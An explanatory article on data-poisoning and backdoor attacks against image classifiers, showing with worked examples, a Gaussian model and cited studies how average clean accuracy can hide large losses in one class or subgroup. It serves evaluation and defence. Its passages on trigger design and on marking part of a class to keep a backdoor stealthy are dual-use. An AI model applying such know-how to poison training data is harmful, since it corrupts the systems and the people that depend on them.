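# Damage to single classes and subgroups that overall clean accuracy hides after data poisoning

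## How a steady average can hide a damaged class or group

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples a machine-learning model learns from. The model is often a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "disease" or "no disease" for a chest X-ray. Developers train a classifier on one set of labelled inputs, the training set, and score it on a separate set, the test set. The usual score is accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly.

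An attacker who controls a small part of the training set can often change what the classifier learns, and usually wants nobody to notice. Researchers judge how stealthy an attack is mostly by how little it changes accuracy on ordinary test inputs. But that accuracy is an average over every class and subgroup in the test set, so it can stay the same while accuracy on one of them gets much worse.

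### Ways to poison a classifier

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines "availability poisoning" as attacks that degrade a model on all inputs alike, and observes that ordinary performance measures usually expose them. Average accuracy can hide attacks that degrade a model on only some inputs.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner, to some of the training images and labels them as a target class the attacker has chosen. The model learns to assign images with the trigger to that class. This is dirty-label poisoning because the altered images have the wrong labels. The source class is the true class of the images the attacker wants misclassified, and a backdoor may have one source class or cover every class except the target. In clean-label poisoning, every label is correct and the attacker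 alters only the inputs, which suits settings where someone else does the labelling. NIST gives the example of malware files, which attackers can submit to a shared database but which antivirus tools label. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than dirty-label ones.

In label flipping, the attacker changes training labels or adds examples with false labels, such as by labeling some cats as dogs. The attacker doesn't alter the inputs or add a trigger, so any harm affects ordinary inputs.

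Other attacks target less than a whole class. NIST uses the term "targeted poisoning" for attacks on a few chosen inputs, perhaps a single photograph. One error in a test set of 10,000 images lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, and the targeted photograph is probably not in the test set anyway. A subpopulation attack targets a wider subset of inputs that share a feature or lie close together in the model's internal representation, whether or not anyone has labelled that subset. The number of poisoned examples it needs is proportional to the size of the subpopulation, so a small group can be attacked with few of them.

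Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, describe the two measures the field uses to judge a backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants. They leave the target class out of the second measure, because a correct classification of those inputs would look the same as a successful attack. A backdoor counts as stealthy at test time when the poisoned model and a benign one have similar clean accuracy. Neither measures the model's accuracy on clean images of a single class.

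Guo and colleagues also distinguish the poisoned share of the whole training set from the poisoned share of one class, and the two can differ greatly. If an attacker poisons 500 of the 5,000 images in one class, and the training set has 50,000 images, the overall rate is 1% and the rate within that class is 10%.

### What relabelling does to two classes

Suppose an attacker relabels some cat images in a training set as dogs, so that "cat" is the source class and "dog" the target. A confusion matrix shows the effect by counting, for each true class, how many test images the model assigns to each class. The matrix below uses invented counts, with 1,000 test images per class, to compare the poisoned model with a clean control model trained in the same way on the same data without the poison.

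| True class | Control says cat | Control says dog | Control says horse | Poisoned says cat | Poisoned says dog | Poisoned says horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 900 | 60 | 40 | 820 | 140 | 40 |
| Dog | 80 | 880 | 40 | 30 | 930 | 40 |
| Horse | 30 | 30 | 940 | 30 | 30 | 940 |

Class recall is the share of a class's inputs that the model assigns to that class. For cats it falls from 90% to 82%. Class precision is the share of the inputs assigned to a class that truly belong to it. For dogs it falls from 90.7% (880 of 970) to 84.5% (930 of 1,100), because more of the images classified as dogs are cats. Recall for dogs rises from 88% to 93%, because the false labels have moved the boundary between the two classes. The model now tends to classify ambiguous images as dogs, and some of them really are dogs. Dog recall does not always rise, because a model whose learned features distinguish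 the classes poorly may lose recall in both.

Overall accuracy falls from 90.7% to 89.7%. Someone who checked only overall accuracy and recall for the target class would see a slight drop in accuracy and an improvement in recall.

Label flipping directly affects how the model classifies ordinary images. The effect of a dirty-label backdoor on these images depends on how well the model ties the false labels to the trigger. If it ties them perfectly, it still classifies cats without a patch as cats, and the confusion matrix hardly changes. Otherwise, it partly learns to apply the false labels to clean images too.

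### Dilution and cancellation

Divide the test set into groups so that every input belongs to exactly one. Let $w_g$ be the share of the test set in group $g$, and $\Delta A_g$ the change in accuracy within it. Then the change in overall accuracy is

$$\Delta A = \sum_g w_g\,\Delta A_g .$$

Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, state this identity for a model's classes before and after an attempted backdoor removal. It also applies to other groups, such as hospitals or age bands, as long as they do not overlap. In the matrix above, changes of −8, +5 and 0 points, with equal shares of one third, give the fall of 1 point.

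A loss in one class or group may barely change the average, even if no other improves. With ten equal classes, a fall of 5 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 0.5 points. With a hundred classes, the same fall lowers it by 0.05. If overall accuracy falls by $d$ and no group improves, a group with share $w$ of the test set may have lost as much as $d/w$. *SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of triggers for image backdoors, reports a drop in clean accuracy of less than 1% in almost all cases. Read as percentage points, a drop of that size could include a loss of nearly 10 points in one of ten equal classes, or nearly 50 points in a group that makes up 2% of the test set. The averages don't show whether any such loss occurred.

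Even that bound fails when other classes gain accuracy. If one class loses 20 points and another of equal size gains 20, overall accuracy does not change. This can happen in practice because the boundary shift that lowers the source class's recall tends to raise the target class's recall, and in some simple models one can calculate the offset exactly. The gain can also come from classes other than the target. Song and colleagues report a backdoor repair that raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points on a 100-class image set while the worst-hit class lost between 24 and 26 points.

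Some papers give every class equal weight so that large classes do not dominate the average. Gains in some classes can still offset losses in others, so this average can also hide a damaged class.

### Measures that keep groups apart

Reporting performance group by group goes by the name of disaggregated evaluation. When the attacker's aim is known, two figures matter most. Damage to the attacked group is the rise in error on the group the attacker aimed at, compared with a clean control model. Damage elsewhere is the rise in error on all other inputs, against the same control. If the attacked group has share $w$, then

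$$\text{fall in overall accuracy} = w \times \text{damage to the attacked group} + (1-w) \times \text{damage elsewhere},$$

so a paper that gives the overall fall, the group's fall and the group's size lets its readers work out the rest.

Where nobody knows which group to watch, a common summary is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among a stated set of groups:

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \min_g A_g .$$

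*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) applies the same idea to training by minimising the highest loss among stated groups instead of the average loss. Worst-group accuracy can miss damage from poisoning, though. If one group's accuracy is 80% both before and after the attack, and poisoning lowers another's from 95% to 85%, the minimum is still 80%. The largest drop in any group relative to the control, $\max_g (A_g^{\text{control}} - A_g^{\text{poisoned}})$, shows this damage. Song and colleagues use the equivalent measure for repaired models, the largest drop in any class from before repair to after. They also report the average drop over the worst-hit fifth of classes, which distinguishes severe damage to one class from damage to many.

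Fairness researchers have their own measures for groups of people. Take a yes-or-no classifier, with a loan as the positive outcome, and two groups, 0 and 1. The demographic parity gap compares how often each group receives a positive prediction. With $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction and $S$ for the group, *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines parity as equality of two probabilities, and the gap is the absolute difference between them:

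$$\Delta_{\text{DP}} = \left| P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=0) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=1) \right| .$$

When there are more than two groups, *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) uses either the largest difference between any two groups or the average difference over all pairs.

The equalised odds gap brings in the truth. It compares the true positive rate (TPR), the share of truly positive people whom the model marks positive, and the false positive rate (FPR), the share of truly negative people whom it marks positive. In the form that *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (2023) uses, it is

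$$\Delta_{\text{EO}} = \left| \text{TPR}_0 - \text{TPR}_1 \right| + \left| \text{FPR}_0 - \text{FPR}_1 \right| .$$

Some papers halve this sum and call it average odds, so one paper may report 10 points and another 5 for the same gap. The equal opportunity gap uses only the true positive part of the sum.

All these gaps measure differences between groups, not the harm done to each group. If poisoning cuts the true positive rate by 10 points in both groups, the equalised odds gap does not change. The demographic parity gap does not depend on whether predictions are correct, so it can shrink while errors increase. A study that reports only gaps therefore also needs to report each group's accuracy.

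### How large a difference has to be

Splitting a test set into groups leaves fewer inputs in each, and each score becomes less certain. For a class with $n$ test images and recall $p$, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

The standard error of recall describes how far measured recall typically strays from the value that unlimited similar images would give. With 1,000 images and 90% recall, it is about 0.95 percentage points. For the difference between two such independent scores, it is about 1.3 points, so chance alone could produce an apparent fall of 2 points. With 10 images and 50% recall, the standard error is about 16 points for one model and 22 for the difference between two.

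Even the formula is unreliable on samples that small. If a model gets all ten images right, the formula gives a sampling error of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated the problem for language model tests, where the arithmetic is the same. With 100 test items, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions. The 95% Wilson interval for 5 right out of 10 runs from 24% to 76%, and for 10 out of 10 from 72% to 100%. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) points out that evaluators often avoid the difficulty by leaving small groups out or merging them into an "other" category. Damage to the smallest groups is therefore the least likely to be noticed.

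A cheap gain in precision comes from testing the control and the poisoned model on the same images. Both will find many of the same images hard, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the resulting reduction in variance "free". McNemar's test, which *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) prefers to a comparison of two proportions, uses only the images on which the models disagree. Let $b$ be the number that only the control gets right and $c$ the number that only the poisoned model gets right. The statistic is

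$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} .$$

Suppose recall on 1,000 images falls from 90% to 88% because 35 images become wrong ($b=35$) and 15 become right ($c=15$). If the two scores are treated as independent, the 2-point drop has a standard error of 1.4 points, which is inconclusive. The paired statistic is 8, well above 3.84, the value that chance alone exceeds about one time in twenty.

That result shows that two particular models differ, but not yet that the poison caused the difference, because training is random. The seed sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples, so a new seed gives a new model. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports that the seed alone could change accuracy by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10, a standard image set with ten classes and 1,000 test images in each. A 5-point fall in one class would lower the average by the same amount.

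Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, ran one CIFAR-10 training 60,000 times. Accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs lay 1.4 points apart. Most of this variation reflected the limited size of the test set. When Jordan split the test images in half, the top quarter of runs on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that misclassify image $i$, the variance between runs came close to

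$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i),$$

the value one would expect if each run's errors on different images were independent. Applied to a single class with a tenth of the images, this formula implies a standard deviation about $\sqrt{10}$ times as large, or nearly half a point for a class of typical difficulty. Jordan found two exceptions, unstable training and test data that differ from the training data, in which runs differed in real quality. A poisoned training set does differ from a clean test set, so it would be unwise to assume that poisoned models vary as little as clean ones.

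The random seed matters more for gaps between groups of people. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained small networks 50 times under identical settings on tasks such as predicting income. The gap in average odds between women and men varied widely from run to run, while overall performance varied much less. The main cause was the order of the training data, and the gap jumped even between consecutive passes through the data within a single run. Predictions for under-represented groups were the most volatile. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) describes a study in which one of two identically trained models could meet a US legal threshold for fairness while the other failed it. Researchers who compare one poisoned model with one control can therefore mistake the effect of the seed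 for an attack on a minority, or miss a real attack because the seed happened to mask the damage.

The remedy is to train several models of each kind and compare their averages, but repeated seeds do not replace the standard error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates noise in a model's predictions from noise in the choice of test items. Repeated runs reveal only the first, because every run uses the same items. If one model always gets the same 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another always gets 52 right, rerunning them will never change the result. A fresh set of 100 questions could easily reverse it, since the standard deviation of each count is 5.

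Searching for the worst group introduces bias, because the lowest of many noisy scores is usually low partly by chance. If two equally good models have a true recall of 70% in each of 100 classes, and each model is tested on a separate set of 100 images per class, the largest apparent fall in any class will be about 16 points by chance alone. Testing both models on the same images would make this apparent fall smaller but would not eliminate it.

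Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the common summaries of disparity, including the difference between the best and worst groups, are all biased upwards in this way. In one of their simulations, 100 groups of 50 people each had a true accuracy of exactly 80%. Samples of that size will typically put the lowest group near 65% and the highest above 90%. The expected value of the measured variance between groups is the true variance plus the average squared standard error of the groups, which one can estimate and subtract. Uncertainty intervals that resample the data need a further correction. Without either correction, the nominal 95% intervals in the equal-accuracy simulation never contained the true variance of zero; with both, they did so 99.7% of the time. On a real census data set, differences in true positive rate between racial and age groups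 appeared certain before the same corrections, but afterwards Lum and colleagues could not distinguish them from zero.

This bias does not affect a group that the investigator chooses before seeing the results. In a poisoning experiment, the investigator knows the attacked class or subpopulation from the start and can measure its damage directly with a paired comparison over several seeds. For damage to other groups, where no group is chosen in advance, the investigator can pick the worst-hit group on one half of the test set and measure its damage on the other half, or can check how large the worst drop in group accuracy is between two sets of clean control models.

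## How poison moves the boundary between source and target class

A classifier's decision boundary is the surface in the space of possible inputs where its answer changes from one class to another. As in the example of cats and dogs, poison that pushes this boundary into the source class lowers that class's accuracy and tends to raise the target class's. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a backdoored classifier simple enough that both effects can be calculated exactly. The paper mainly studies how strong a trigger the attacker needs and reports only average clean accuracy, but its formulas also give the accuracy of each class.

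### A backdoor simple enough to solve

The data consist of two bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds of points with the same shape, one for each class. The source class has its centre at $\mu$ and the label +1. The target class has its centre at $-\mu$ and the label −1. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of the source class, shifts those points by a trigger of strength $\alpha$ in a fixed direction $v$, and changes their labels to −1. The training data then contain three clouds:

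| Cloud | Share of training data | Centre | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean source | $(1-\pi)/2$ | $\mu$ | +1 |
| Clean target | $1/2$ | $-\mu$ | −1 |
| Poisoned | $\pi/2$ | $\mu+\alpha v$ | −1 |

$\pi$ is the poisoned fraction of the source class alone, so $\pi=0.1$ means that 5% of all training data are poisoned. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) studies almost the same mixture but defines the poison fraction over the whole training set, so the same attack would have a poison fraction of 0.05 there.

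Two more numbers describe the problem. The class separation $S$ is the distance from each class centre to the midpoint between them, in standard deviations of the noise within a class. The scaled trigger size $A$ is the length of the trigger's shift in the same units. With $\Sigma$ for the covariance of the noise,

$$S=\sqrt{\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu},\qquad A=\alpha\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}.$$

Seddik and Seddik focus on "hidden" triggers, which are perpendicular to the line between the class centres after the noise is scaled. A hidden trigger has no effect on a clean classifier.

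The classifier gives each input a score $f(x)$ and predicts the source class if the score is positive. In the linear version, the score is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus a constant $c$. The other version, a "quadratic neuron", adds a term $\frac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2$, which is proportional to the square of one learned feature. Seddik and Seddik align this feature with the trigger, as an idealised version of what a neural network learns. They fit both versions by least squares, which minimises the average squared difference between score and label, and assume unlimited training data, so there is no sampling noise.

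Without poison, both versions reduce to the same linear classifier, whose boundary lies halfway between the classes. Its accuracy on each class is $\Phi(S)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $S$, which is 93.3% for $S=1.5$.

### Why the two changes cancel

Seddik and Seddik prove that a small amount of poison changes the accuracies of the two clean classes by equal and opposite amounts. Let $\zeta$ be the noise in a source input along the line between the class centres. The clean classifier gives that input the score $\sigma_0(S+\zeta)$, where $\sigma_0=S/(1+S^2)$. Poison changes the score to

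$$f=\sigma_0(S+\zeta)+\pi f_1+O(\pi^2),$$

where $f_1$ is the change per unit of poison and $O(\pi^2)$ stands for terms that shrink with the square of $\pi$.

The first step is to find where the source input crosses the boundary. It used to cross at $\zeta=-S$. Now it crosses at

$$\zeta^\star=-S-\frac{\pi}{\sigma_0}f_1+O(\pi^2),$$

with $f_1$ taken at the old crossing point. The model classifies the input correctly if $\zeta$ exceeds $\zeta^\star$, which has probability

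$$\Phi(-\zeta^\star)=\Phi(S)+\frac{\pi}{\sigma_0}\varphi(S)f_1+O(\pi^2),$$

where $\varphi(S)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $S$. The remaining step is to average over the noise in all other directions. If $\delta$ is the average of $f_1$ over the old boundary, the source class's accuracy becomes $\Phi(S)+\pi\varphi(S)\delta/\sigma_0$, again up to terms in $\pi^2$.

A target input reaches the old boundary at $\zeta=+S$ instead. But it is the same boundary, and the noise in the other directions has the same distribution, so the average change in score is the same $\delta$. The only difference is that a target input needs a negative score. A change that costs the source class accuracy therefore gives the target class exactly as much:

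$$\text{source: }\Phi(S)+\frac{\pi\varphi(S)}{\sigma_0}\delta,\qquad \text{target: }\Phi(S)-\frac{\pi\varphi(S)}{\sigma_0}\delta .$$

Average accuracy stays at $\Phi(S)$ up to terms in $\pi^2$. The two clouds are equally dense at the midpoint, so a small shift of the boundary gains as many target inputs as it loses source inputs. The clean boundary also maximizes average accuracy for these data, so small shifts have almost no effect on the average. The accuracy of a single class is not at its maximum there, so it changes in proportion to the amount of poison.

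### How much the source class loses

For the linear classifier and a hidden trigger, the source class's accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_\mu S+c}{\sqrt{w_\mu^2+w_v^2}}\right),$$

where $w_\mu$ is the weight along the line between the classes and $w_v$ the weight along the trigger. Seddik and Seddik give exact expressions for all three quantities. To first order in $\pi$, they reduce to

$$w_\mu=\frac{(1-\pi)S}{1+S^2},\qquad w_v=-\frac{\pi A(1+2S^2)}{2(1+S^2)},\qquad c=-\pi .$$

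Since $w_v$ is proportional to $\pi$ and enters the formula only as a square, it drops out at this order. What remains inside $\Phi$ is $S+c/w_\mu$, or $S-\pi(1+S^2)/S$. The boundary has moved towards the source class by $\pi(1+S^2)/S$ standard deviations, and

$$\text{loss in source accuracy}\approx \pi\,\varphi(S)\,\frac{1+S^2}{S}.$$

This shift comes from the constant $c$. Relabelling lowers the average label in the training set from 0 to $-\pi$, and the average score from a least-squares fit with a constant always equals the average label. The poisoned inputs still lie beside the other source inputs along the line between the classes, so the average position along that line does not change. The fit can match the lower average only by subtracting about $\pi$ from every score, including those of clean inputs.

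The result does not depend on the trigger's size, so to first order a backdoor affects clean inputs exactly as label flipping would. The quadratic neuron has the same first-order loss because the changes in its constant and curvature add up to the same $-\pi$ on the old boundary.

When $S=1.5$, $A=1$ and $\pi=0.1$, the first-order formula predicts that the source class loses 2.8 percentage points of accuracy and the target class gains the same amount. The exact formulas give a source accuracy of 89.4%, down 3.9 points, and a target accuracy of 95.6%, up 2.3 points. The average falls by 0.8 points to 92.5%. With a tenth as much poison, the source class loses 0.29 points, the target class gains 0.27, and the average falls by only 0.008. The source class's loss is then about 13 times smaller but the fall in the average is about 100 times smaller, so the average becomes a worse guide to the damage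 as the amount of poison decreases.

However, a trigger of this size hardly works. The attack success rate is 14%, and the clean model already misclassifies 7% of source inputs. The table applies the exact formulas to stronger triggers, still with $S=1.5$ and $\pi=0.1$. All figures are percentages.

| Model and trigger | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Average | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
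| Clean control | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 6.7 |
| Linear, $A=0$ (label flipping) | 89.6 | 95.9 | 92.8 | 10.4 |
| Linear, $A=1$ | 89.4 | 95.6 | 92.5 | 14.1 |
| Linear, $A=5$ | 89.8 | 93.4 | 91.6 | 73.1 |
| Linear, $A=10$ | 91.4 | 93.4 | 92.4 | 94.0 |
| Quadratic, $A=5$ | 92.0 | 93.9 | 93.0 | 86.2 |
| Either, $A$ very large | 92.8 | 93.8 | 93.3 | 98.6 |

In this example, the damage to the source class is greatest when the backdoor is weakest. As the trigger grows, the model associates the false labels more closely with the trigger, and accuracy on clean source inputs recovers. The quadratic neuron learns this association better than the linear classifier does. At $A=5$, it has a higher attack success rate and about a third of the damage to the source class.

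The cancellation also breaks down for the linear classifier at $A=5$, where the source class loses 3.5 points and the target class gains almost nothing. The boundary has tilted towards the trigger, which lets the classifier detect it, but harmless noise in the trigger's direction now causes errors in both classes. These errors offset the target class's gain and add to the source class's loss.

### How far the calculation carries over

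The cancellation is exact only when the two classes are the same size and have Gaussian noise of the same shape. In a model with ten classes, inputs that leave the source class can be assigned to any of several others, and the clean boundary is rarely the best possible one.

The direction of the shift is more reliable than its size, because much of the size comes from least squares. With pure label flipping, $\pi=0.1$ and $S=1.5$, a classifier that learned the poisoned data perfectly would put its boundary where the two labels are equally likely. That is a shift of $-\ln(1-2\pi)/(2S)$, or 0.07 standard deviations, and the source class would lose about 1 point of accuracy. Least squares shifts the boundary by 0.24 standard deviations, and the source class loses 3.7 points. Most neural networks train on a different loss, so the factor $(1+S^2)/S$ isn't a prediction for them.

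The experiments by Seddik and Seddik do not settle whether poisoning changes accuracy within each class. They estimated the centres and covariance of three pairs of image classes (handwritten 3s and 8s, pullovers and coats, and ships and birds), drew 10,000 training points for each pair from Gaussian distributions with those parameters, and poisoned them. Across poison fractions from 1% to 5% of the source class, and three trigger strengths, average clean accuracy for a given model and data set varied by no more than about 1 point. This is consistent with the theory, but also with no change in either class. At $\pi=0.05$ and $S=1.5$, the first-order formula predicts a loss of 1.4 points in the source class, and detecting it would require a separate score for each class.

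The theory may describe images only loosely. It predicts that the clean accuracies of the quadratic neuron and the linear classifier differ only by terms in $\pi^2$. On the handwritten digits, however, the quadratic neuron reached 97% and the linear classifier 85%, even with only 1% of the source class poisoned.

### Triggered images as missing data

With a very strong trigger, the boundary shift in both versions of the model falls to $\pi/(2S(1-\pi))$. That is almost the shift one would get by deleting the poisoned inputs from the training set. Deleting a fraction $\pi$ of the source class and fitting by least squares moves the boundary by

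$$\frac{\pi(2-\pi)}{4S(1-\pi)},$$

which has the same first-order term, $\pi/(2S)$. For $\pi=0.1$ and $S=1.5$, the two shifts are 0.037 and 0.035 standard deviations. The model has learned to treat triggered inputs separately, so they no longer teach it anything about ordinary members of the source class. What is left is a class with fewer examples, and the boundary moves slightly towards it.

Wu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing Backdoor Attack*, had found a similar effect in neural networks and named it "pseudo-deletion". They took one class from a set of handwritten digits (the digit 8) and one from a set of face photographs (male faces), and either deleted a share of the class's training images or added a trigger to the same share. Test accuracy fell by similar amounts either way. When they added a trigger to 10% of a class and tracked the training loss, the loss on the triggered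 images soon fell orders of magnitude below the loss on normal ones. An image with almost no loss contributes almost nothing to further updates of the network, so for much of training, adding the trigger had nearly the same effect as deleting the images.

Adding a trigger to every image in a class did not have quite the same effect as deleting the class. The network still got about 5% of that class right at test time, compared with 0% after deletion. Wu and colleagues infer that triggered images keep some influence on the boundary between normal images. They describe adding triggers but not changing labels, and if the labels stayed correct, any remaining influence would have helped the class. In a dirty-label attack, the remaining influence hurts the source class instead. The Gaussian model shows this effect. If half the source class carries false labels and a very strong trigger, source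 accuracy falls to 87.8%, compared with 89.4% if the same half is deleted.

Pseudo-deletion therefore gives a rough lower bound on the damage that a dirty-label backdoor does to its source class. The bound is higher when the class had few examples to begin with or when the attacker poisons most of them.

### Target regions that surround clean images

*Model X-ray* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) detects backdoored image classifiers by mapping the regions that a network assigns to each class. The method picks three clean images at random, which define a flat plane through the space of all possible images, and records the class that the network assigns to each point in a 100-by-100 grid on that plane. In a clean model, the classes of the three images cover much of the plane. In most backdoored models, their regions shrink and the target class's region expands to surround them. On two image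 sets with ten classes each, the target class sometimes covered 80% to 90% of the area.

Average accuracy hardly fell in some of the clearest cases, although one might expect a backdoored network to misclassify many clean images as the target class. On ImageNet-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, a backdoor triggered by a simple patch lowered average accuracy from 98.5% to 98.3%. In the plane through three clean images, the share of the area assigned to those images' classes still separated the backdoored models from the clean ones perfectly.

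The explanation is that area and error measure different things. Let $R$ be the region that the poison has transferred from one class to the target, and $p(x)$ the density of natural inputs from the first class. The new errors in that class are

$$\int_R p(x)\,dx .$$

The number of errors a region adds depends on how many natural inputs fall in it, so a thin strip through a dense part of the class can add many, while a huge region that natural inputs never reach adds none. Su and colleagues extend their planes beyond the three images by a factor of 5 in each direction, where earlier work used 1, because some backdoors show up only at that range. Nearly all of the area on their maps therefore lies outside the triangle between the images, where most points don't resemble natural photographs.

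The quadratic neuron reproduces the effect in two dimensions. With $S=1.5$, $A=5$ and $\pi=0.1$, its source region is the inside of a parabola,

$$s>0.102\,(t^2+t)-0.031,$$

where $s$ is the position along the line between the classes and $t$ the position along the trigger. In a square 100 standard deviations wide, centred between the classes, the target region covers about 85% of the area. In the clean model it covers half. But nearly all clean inputs lie within a few standard deviations of the class centres, where the parabola is almost flat, and the source class loses only 1.3 points of accuracy.

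In *Backdoor Smoothing*, Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020) added random noise to an image 250 times and measured how much the predicted class varied. Predictions varied less for images with a working trigger than for clean images, so triggered images seem to lie well inside a broad target region. Across networks trained on CIFAR-10, variability fell as attack success rose, with a correlation of −0.77. Clean networks can have such regions too. When Grosse and colleagues searched clean networks for patterns that push every image into one class, the patterns they found also made predictions steady.

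These maps do not rule out damage to clean images either. On CIFAR-10, Su and colleagues' clean models averaged 92.5% accuracy, and the four data-poisoning attacks in their main comparison lowered that average by 1.2 to 2.3 points. If all of that loss were in one class, its recall would fall by 12 to 23 points. Su and colleagues don't report accuracy by class, so their results don't show whether the loss was concentrated or spread evenly. The maps also differ between attacks. WaNet, a backdoor attack that slightly warps images, left clean images with larger regions than in a clean model, perhaps because the warping made the network more robust.

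### How many inputs lie near the boundary

If errors depend on where natural inputs lie, poison should do little harm to clean inputs when few of them are near the boundary. This holds in the Gaussian model. Raising $S$ from 1.5 to 3 increases the first-order shift of the boundary from $2.2\pi$ to $3.3\pi$ standard deviations, but the density of inputs at the boundary falls so much that the loss in source accuracy is 19 times smaller. With 1% of the source class poisoned, the loss is 0.28 percentage points at $S=1.5$ and about 0.015 at $S=3$.

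Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, make a general version of this argument. Suppose that $k$ of the $N$ training examples are poisoned, and that together they change the network's parameters by at most $\rho$, an amount proportional to $k/N$. If $R$ is the largest size that an input's features can have, no class's score can change by more than $R\rho$. An input's margin is the lead of the correct class's score over the runner-up. Poison can turn a correct prediction into an error only if the margin was below $2R\rho$. Feng and colleagues assume that the share of clean inputs with a margin below $t$ is at most $\nu t$, so that $\nu$ measures how crowded the boundary is. New errors then affect at most a share

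$$2\nu R\rho$$

of clean inputs. To bound $\rho$, they also assume that the training loss is strongly convex, with a single minimum like a bowl. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, and it does not hold for deep networks in general.

Even where the bound holds, it limits only the average. If all the inputs near the boundary belong to one class that makes up a fraction $w$ of the test set, new errors could affect up to $2\nu R\rho/w$ of that class. A class that closely resembles the target class has more of its inputs near the shared boundary than other classes do, so it is the most likely to lose accuracy unnoticed.

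*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) bounds the average error on clean inputs differently. One of its proofs uses the sum of two terms. The first depends on how far the trained model falls short of the best possible predictor for the poisoned data, and the second on how far that predictor differs, on clean inputs, from the best one for clean data. With a single poisoned input, the two ideal predictors differ only at that input, so the second term disappears if natural inputs never coincide with it. Any damage to clean classes must then come from imperfect learning. In the Gaussian model with a weak trigger, by contrast, the poisoned inputs overlap the source class, so even a perfect learner would misclassify more source inputs.

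The measurements by Feng and colleagues are less uniform than their theory. They attacked two kinds of image classifier, convolutional networks and transformers, by poisoning only 0.01% of the training data with a trigger designed to exploit sparse regions near the boundary. On CIFAR-10, when they tuned the trigger on the same network design that they attacked, average clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the control for convolutional networks and within 0.7 points for transformers. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the convolutional networks lost between 2.2 and 7.6 points, while the transformers lost at most 1.5. The poisoned share was the same in every case, so either some networks are far more sensitive than others or something besides the poison lowered their accuracy. Feng and colleagues report only averages, so we can't tell from their results whether the losses on TinyImageNet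 fell on classes near the target.

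## Image backdoors measured class by class on clean inputs

Few papers on image backdoors report recall for each class on images without the trigger, and even fewer include a control model trained on clean data. The studies that report results by class suggest that the damage to a class depends largely on how many of its unaltered examples the attacker leaves in the training set.

### Marking every image in a class

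In *Are You Tampering With My Data?*, Alberti, Pondenkandath and colleagues (2018) tested an extreme clean-label backdoor. They picked one pixel position at random and set its blue value to zero in every training image of one class, such as aeroplanes. A network can then identify the training aeroplanes by that pixel alone, without learning what aeroplanes look like. At test time, they altered the same pixel in images of a second class and left the aeroplane images unaltered. They expected the network to classify the second class as aeroplanes and the real aeroplanes as something else.

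They trained six networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers. On CIFAR-10, adding the pixel raised the error on the second class from between 3% and 29% to between 42% and 90%. For the unmarked aeroplanes, they present confusion matrices instead of a table, and conclude that the attack can prevent a network from recognising a class once the pixel is gone. Wu and colleagues measured 5% recall after marking a whole class, which gives an idea of how large this effect can be.

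In a clean test set with ten equal classes, such a failure would lower overall accuracy by 9 or 10 points, which a developer would notice. This attack stayed hidden because Alberti and colleagues had also altered the pixel in the validation set, the held-out images that developers use to monitor training, and not because of averaging. The accuracy curves they plotted for one network looked the same with and without the attack. A developer who splits a poisoned data set into training and validation parts would face the same problem, and even a per-class table would show nothing wrong. To detect the failure, the developer needs test images from a source the attacker did not reach.

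Alberti and colleagues wanted to demonstrate the failure on ordinary aeroplanes, but they note that a real attacker would prefer to avoid that failure, perhaps by marking only half of the class. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) marked only part of the target class in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*. They argue that the trigger should be sufficient but not necessary for the network to predict the target class. The network ignores the trigger if the attacker marks too few images, and relies on it instead of learning the real features of the class if the attacker marks too many.

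On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Barni and colleagues added a faint brightness gradient to between 20% and 40% of one digit's training images. Clean accuracy stayed above 97%, compared with 99% without the attack. They also plotted results for each digit from a network trained with 30% of the 3s marked, and described its classification of unmarked digits as nearly perfect. On 16 classes of German traffic signs, they added a faint wave pattern to 20% of one class's training images. Clean accuracy was above 95% in every class, compared with about 98% overall without an attack.

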